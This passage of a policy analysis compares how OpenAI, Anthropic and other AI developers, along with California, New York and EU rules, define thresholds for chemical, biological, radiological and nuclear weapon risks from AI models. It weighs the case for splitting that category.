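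OpenAI tracks a risk if it meets five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on Meta's framework:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from frontier AI to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** a plausible scenario would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
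- **Net new:** without frontier AI, existing tools (such as those of 2021) could not produce the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of attacker.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

OpenAI gives several reasons for moving nuclear weapons to the research group. Basic design information is public, but building a working weapon takes much more expertise, which is classified. A builder also faces physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material and specialised equipment. Because the law controls both the information and the equipment, OpenAI concludes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

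None of these reasons is specifically about radiological weapons. OpenAI calls them a "related but distinct" risk and says its nuclear work informs its work on them. It gives nuclear research priority because it expects nuclear weapons to do much more harm.

OpenAI doesn't say which of the five criteria nuclear and radiological weapons fail. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, which implies that both meet all five. In the table, "OpenAI" marks a judgement the company states or clearly implies. "Inferred" marks a judgement that OpenAI has not endorsed, made by applying its criteria to the evidence about each weapon.

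| Criterion | Biological | Chemical | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | OpenAI: yes | OpenAI: yes | Inferred: yes, through help with getting a source | Inferred: doubtful for small groups, more likely for states |
| Measurable | OpenAI: yes | OpenAI: yes, using biology tests | Inferred: mostly | OpenAI: not fully |
| Severe | OpenAI: yes | OpenAI: yes | Inferred: mainly through economic damage or reactor sabotage | OpenAI: yes |
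| Net new | OpenAI: yes | OpenAI: yes | Inferred: probably not for a simple dirty bomb | Inferred: doubtful |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | OpenAI: yes | OpenAI: yes | Inferred: yes | Inferred: yes |

Biological weapons meet OpenAI's criteria most easily, and the case for chemical weapons is less certain than its decision suggests. The worst terrorist attack with a nerve agent killed 13 people, far below the thousands of deaths that OpenAI requires. A chemical release can kill thousands, as an industrial accident did in Bhopal, India, in 1984, but an attacker would have to cause one on that scale. Aum Shinrikyo also made sarin long before modern AI, which counts against the risk being net new. Chemical weapons can still meet that criterion, because it covers who could carry out an attack and at what cost. Aum had trained chemists and plenty of money, so a model that let a novice with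 neither make sarin would add a new risk.

The argument about secrecy is weak for radiological weapons, because most of the relevant information is unclassified and OpenAI had already published o1's results on questions about dirty bombs and the theft of radioactive material. A better reason for not tracking these weapons is that building a dirty bomb takes little expertise, so a model might add little. OpenAI did not make this argument and instead treated radiological weapons the same way as nuclear ones.

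The secrecy argument is stronger for nuclear weapons, but it lets a company avoid tracking a risk because it lacks the access to measure it. The company then makes fewer commitments, even though the danger may be no smaller. The physical barriers are a better argument, at least when the threat is terrorists. Governments can overcome those barriers, so for them OpenAI's case depends more on the difficulty of testing.

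OpenAI kept definitions for the two weapons it moved. The radiological definition covers a model that could meaningfully help someone create a radiological threat. The nuclear definition covers a model that could enable or greatly speed up "the development of or access to a nuclear threat while remaining undetected". This suits nuclear weapons much better than the old shared threshold did, since "access" can include theft and "undetected" fits a secret government programme. But meeting either definition doesn't trigger a fixed response. OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards and consider further steps in consultation with the US government.

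The revision also dropped the "low" and "medium" grades, which OpenAI said had played no practical part in its preparedness work. But o1's "low" was one of the few public ratings any model had received for nuclear and radiological weapons, and the new framework has no equivalent.

### A qualified approval

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who had criticised OpenAI's o1 report, accepted the change for nuclear and radiological weapons, writing, "I can live with that." He considers biological weapons by far the biggest of the four threats and thought nuclear and radiological weapons were still getting their proper share of attention. He also thought the new chemical and biological thresholds made more sense than the old ones.

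Mowshowitz, however, rejects the reasoning behind the change. Under the five criteria, OpenAI tracks only dangers that it can name, measure and connect to a particular path to harm. He calls defending only against moves one can lay out in detail "doomed", especially for AI systems that act on their own. He is much more critical of OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion from the framework, and he regrets the loss of the lower grades because they helped people compare models.

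Mowshowitz's objection applies to nuclear weapons more than his approval suggests. OpenAI says it can't fully study the nuclear threat, so there could be a dangerous ability that it can't describe in detail. He may still be right about priorities, because a company with limited staff will probably prevent more harm by working on pathogens than by writing nuclear questions whose answers it isn't allowed to know.

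### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the company's CBRN thresholds with one for non-novel chemical or biological weapons and another for novel ones. Anthropic's system cards call these CB-1 and CB-2. Anthropic had added its CBRN threshold for state programmes less than a year earlier.

The threshold for non-novel weapons closely follows the old CBRN-3, but covers only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic added that the weapon must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages", which would probably exclude a small chlorine attack.

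Anthropic has already rewritten its threshold for novel weapons. In February the threshold covered significant help, for example to a moderately resourced team with expert support, in making weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. In May Anthropic revised it to "better track the threat model of concern". Under the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the test is whether a model can replace scarce human experts. The model must enable a well-resourced team, with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, to design and deploy a new weapon. Without the model, or with only the best models of 2023, the team would have needed to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

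The new wording lowers the required harm to consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic led to about 15 million excess deaths in its first two years. A chemical doesn't spread from person to person, so even a very toxic new one could hardly kill on that scale. CB-2 therefore seems to be a threshold for biological weapons in practice, although it nominally covers chemical ones too. Anthropic has narrowed its category but hasn't entirely solved the problem of writing one rule for different weapons.

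In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, though it thought the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the February wording of CB-2, such help might have been enough if the weapon was destructive enough, but the May wording requires the model to substitute for a rare specialist. Anthropic later found that Claude Opus 5.5 did not reach CB-2 either.

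### What happened to the other two weapons

When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it gave several reasons for the rewrite, none of them about nuclear or radiological weapons. It had found its thresholds more ambiguous than it expected, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the strictest safeguards alone. Its example of ambiguity came from biology, where models passed most of the quick tests. Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high. Even a long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported gave unclear results.

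The changelog doesn't explain the narrower scope either. It calls version 3.0 a "comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers to the announcement, where Anthropic describes its existing protections as "primarily about risks from chemical and biological weapons", although the threshold that triggered them had covered all four kinds of weapon. The company may have brought the name closer to work it was already doing. It relied on the NNSA for nuclear-risk tests, so it had none of its own to give up.

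Anthropic's new wording suggests another explanation for leaving out nuclear weapons. It describes scarce expertise as the primary barrier to developing novel chemical and biological weapons, and a chatbot can lower that kind of barrier. The primary barrier to a terrorist nuclear bomb is fissile material, which a chatbot can't supply. Severity could explain leaving out dirty bombs, because the policy is about catastrophes and a dirty bomb probably wouldn't cause one. It can't explain leaving out nuclear weapons, because a nuclear explosion in a city would surely count as a catastrophe.

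One other threshold could still cover nuclear weapons. Anthropic promises further measures for models that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that might include energy and "weapons development". These could include teams at a government's nuclear laboratory. But for now Anthropic checks this threshold only for research on AI itself, and a model might help a nuclear programme long before it could replace the programme's staff.

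*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, distinguishes what Anthropic promises to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain at least its current protections and recommends that all frontier developers make a strong case that catastrophic harm won't become much more likely. The policy contains no promise or recommendation for a model that merely helps someone with a nuclear or radiological weapon. Anthropic can keep running the nuclear classifier it built with the NNSA, because the classifier doesn't depend on a threshold in the policy.

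### Where the large developers stand

OpenAI and Anthropic have moved towards the narrower scope that Meta already had. The entries for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI come from METR's December 2025 comparison, and those companies may have changed their policies since.

| Developer | Weapons its thresholds cover | Nuclear and radiological weapons | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Chemical and biological | Research category without a threshold | April 2025 |
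| Anthropic | Chemical and biological | No threshold of their own | July 2026 |
| Meta | Chemical and biological | Outside the policy | December 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | All four | Same thresholds as the other weapons | April 2026 |
| Microsoft | All four | Same thresholds as the other weapons | December 2025 |
| Amazon | All four | Same thresholds as the other weapons | December 2025 |
| xAI | All four | Same thresholds as the other weapons | December 2025 |

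None of the seven companies has a separate threshold for each kind of weapon. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta group chemical and biological weapons together, while the others group all four kinds. Amazon is one of the others, and its own researchers concluded that developers must evaluate each kind independently. That is compatible with Amazon's grouping, because a company can run four separate tests and report them under one heading.

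Companies that cover all four types of weapon have not necessarily done more work on nuclear weapons than the others. Google DeepMind's thresholds depend on scenarios that it doesn't describe, and Anthropic built a nuclear classifier with the NNSA while Anthropic's policy still referred to CBRN as a whole. The table shows which types of weapon each company has made promises about, which is only a rough guide to what it tests.

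### All four weapons in AI law

Unlike the companies, California's legislature kept the CBRN category whole. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025 and requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". One such risk is that a model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

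In Carus's terms, this definition combines a list of weapons with a test of their effects. The Oklahoma City bombing killed well over 50 people but would not qualify under the weapons provision, because the bomb was an ordinary explosive. A dirty bomb could qualify without killing anyone if it contaminated enough expensive property. Radiological weapons therefore fit California's definition better than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which requires damage at least a hundred times greater. The words "expert-level" fit these weapons less well, since an attacker may need more help getting a radioactive source than building the device.

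New York took a similar approach in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered the creation or use of any of the four types of weapon if it killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law. An earlier California AI bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had also named all four.

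In July 2025, the European Union published a voluntary code of practice that developers of general-purpose AI can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code names four risks that signatories must assess: CBRN, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The CBRN entry covers accidents as well as attacks and doesn't set a minimum number of casualties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

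The American AI Action Plan of the same month instructs federal agencies, though it isn't a law. It names all four types of CBRN weapon, as President Biden's executive order did, and adds explosives, but its more detailed measures are about biology. One requires federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers.

### Two frameworks at OpenAI

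OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks two of the four CBRN weapon types, while its Frontier Governance Framework names all four. OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements, including California's law and the European code. In it, OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework reflects the company's own approach to the most serious risks and may define catastrophic risk differently.

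The legal framework lists CBRN among its four risk categories. OpenAI's description closely follows the European code, including the phrase "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". The White House commitments that OpenAI joined in 2023 already contained similar wording about barriers to entry.

OpenAI also sets a much lower threshold for harm in this document than in its Preparedness Framework. The document covers risks that include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. OpenAI's summary omits that California's law also counts serious injuries towards the 50. The omission could matter for chemical attacks, which often injure many more people than they kill.

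OpenAI grades CBRN risk in three tiers:

- **Tier 1:** the model gives little advantage over a search engine, or gives experts minor help.
- **Tier 2:** the model meaningfully helps novices create "known biological or chemical threats".
- **Tier 3:** the model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, such as a new pathogen of the most serious class, or can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help.

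The second and third tiers repeat the chemical and biological thresholds of the Preparedness Framework almost word for word. Although the heading includes radiological weapons, no tier fits a model that could help a novice obtain a radioactive source and build a dirty bomb. That would exceed the minor help described in the first tier, but the second covers only biological and chemical threats, and the third requires something new and highly dangerous.

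OpenAI says that it mainly builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats, repeats its reasons for treating nuclear weapons differently, and promises further research on nuclear and radiological risks. The law has led OpenAI to publish an explanation for nuclear and radiological weapons, which it had stopped tracking, but not to set a threshold for them. It is unclear whether regulators will accept this as enough.

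Anthropic also keeps its legal duties separate from its scaling policy. It says in a footnote to the policy that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and deals with definitions like California's in other documents. One of these is its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers the California, New York and European requirements. The scaling policy, which Anthropic calls its voluntary framework, can therefore leave out nuclear and radiological weapons, but the company still has a legal duty to consider them.

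### Whether to split the category

The best argument for splitting the category is that it makes a threshold usable. OpenAI's old standard was whether a novice could create any CBRN threat, which made little sense for a nuclear bomb. Its new one covers known biological and chemical threats, for which the company has at least related tests. OpenAI could also write a separate description of nuclear risk that mentions access and secrecy, which would have added little to a threshold for pathogens.

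Splitting also makes it easier to match safeguards to weapons. For novel weapons, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying paths to an attack and give policymakers recommendations for early detection and response. This might mean watching for unusual infections in the case of a disease, or putting alarms on hospital radiation sources in the case of a dirty bomb. But a company can match safeguards to weapons without splitting its policy, as Anthropic did when it built its nuclear classifier.

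A narrower policy can also be more honest if it keeps a company from claiming more than it has tested. Such overclaiming can have legal consequences in California, which forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

Splitting a category is risky because a company can drop the parts it finds difficult. In the invented example of a developer with uneven evidence, the developer's confidence that its model was below the threshold would rise from 43 to 90 percent if it dropped radiological and nuclear weapons. It would have learned nothing new about the model, and it would have dropped the two types of weapon it understood least.

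The resulting gap is the main argument for keeping the category whole. Suppose the NNSA told Anthropic that a new model gave a small state valuable help with a secret enrichment plant. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, that could have counted towards the CBRN threshold for state programmes and led to stronger safeguards. The 2026 policy has no threshold for such help unless the model can also do or dramatically speed up the work of a large research team. Anthropic could still act, but it would be deciding after the fact and under commercial pressure, which its original "if-then" promises were supposed to avoid.

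Supporters of the single category can also point to a real but limited benefit, which is that it gives companies and governments a shared language. When a California official, a European regulator and a company all use "CBRN", they at least agree on which weapons they are discussing. But the American government uses the full label and still assigns nuclear tests to one department and most chemical and biological tests to another body. OpenAI can also use the regulators' label while filling in its higher tiers with biology and chemistry.

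The case for the full list is strongest in legislation. Legislators may need years to amend a statute, while companies can revise a policy within months, as Anthropic did four times between February and July 2026. If California had named only biological weapons, its definition could have become outdated as soon as models began to help with another kind. Including all four adds little burden for the state, because the law sets a minimum level of harm and lets developers choose the tests.

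Laws and developers don't need to use the same categories. A law can name all four weapons so that it covers them all, while a developer writes a separate threshold for each one it can assess. This works only if the developer also explains what it is doing about the weapons it has no threshold for. In its legal framework, OpenAI does this reasonably well for nuclear weapons. For radiological weapons, it promises research but gives no separate reason for the missing tier. The argument about fissile material and secret designs doesn't apply, because a radiological weapon needs neither.
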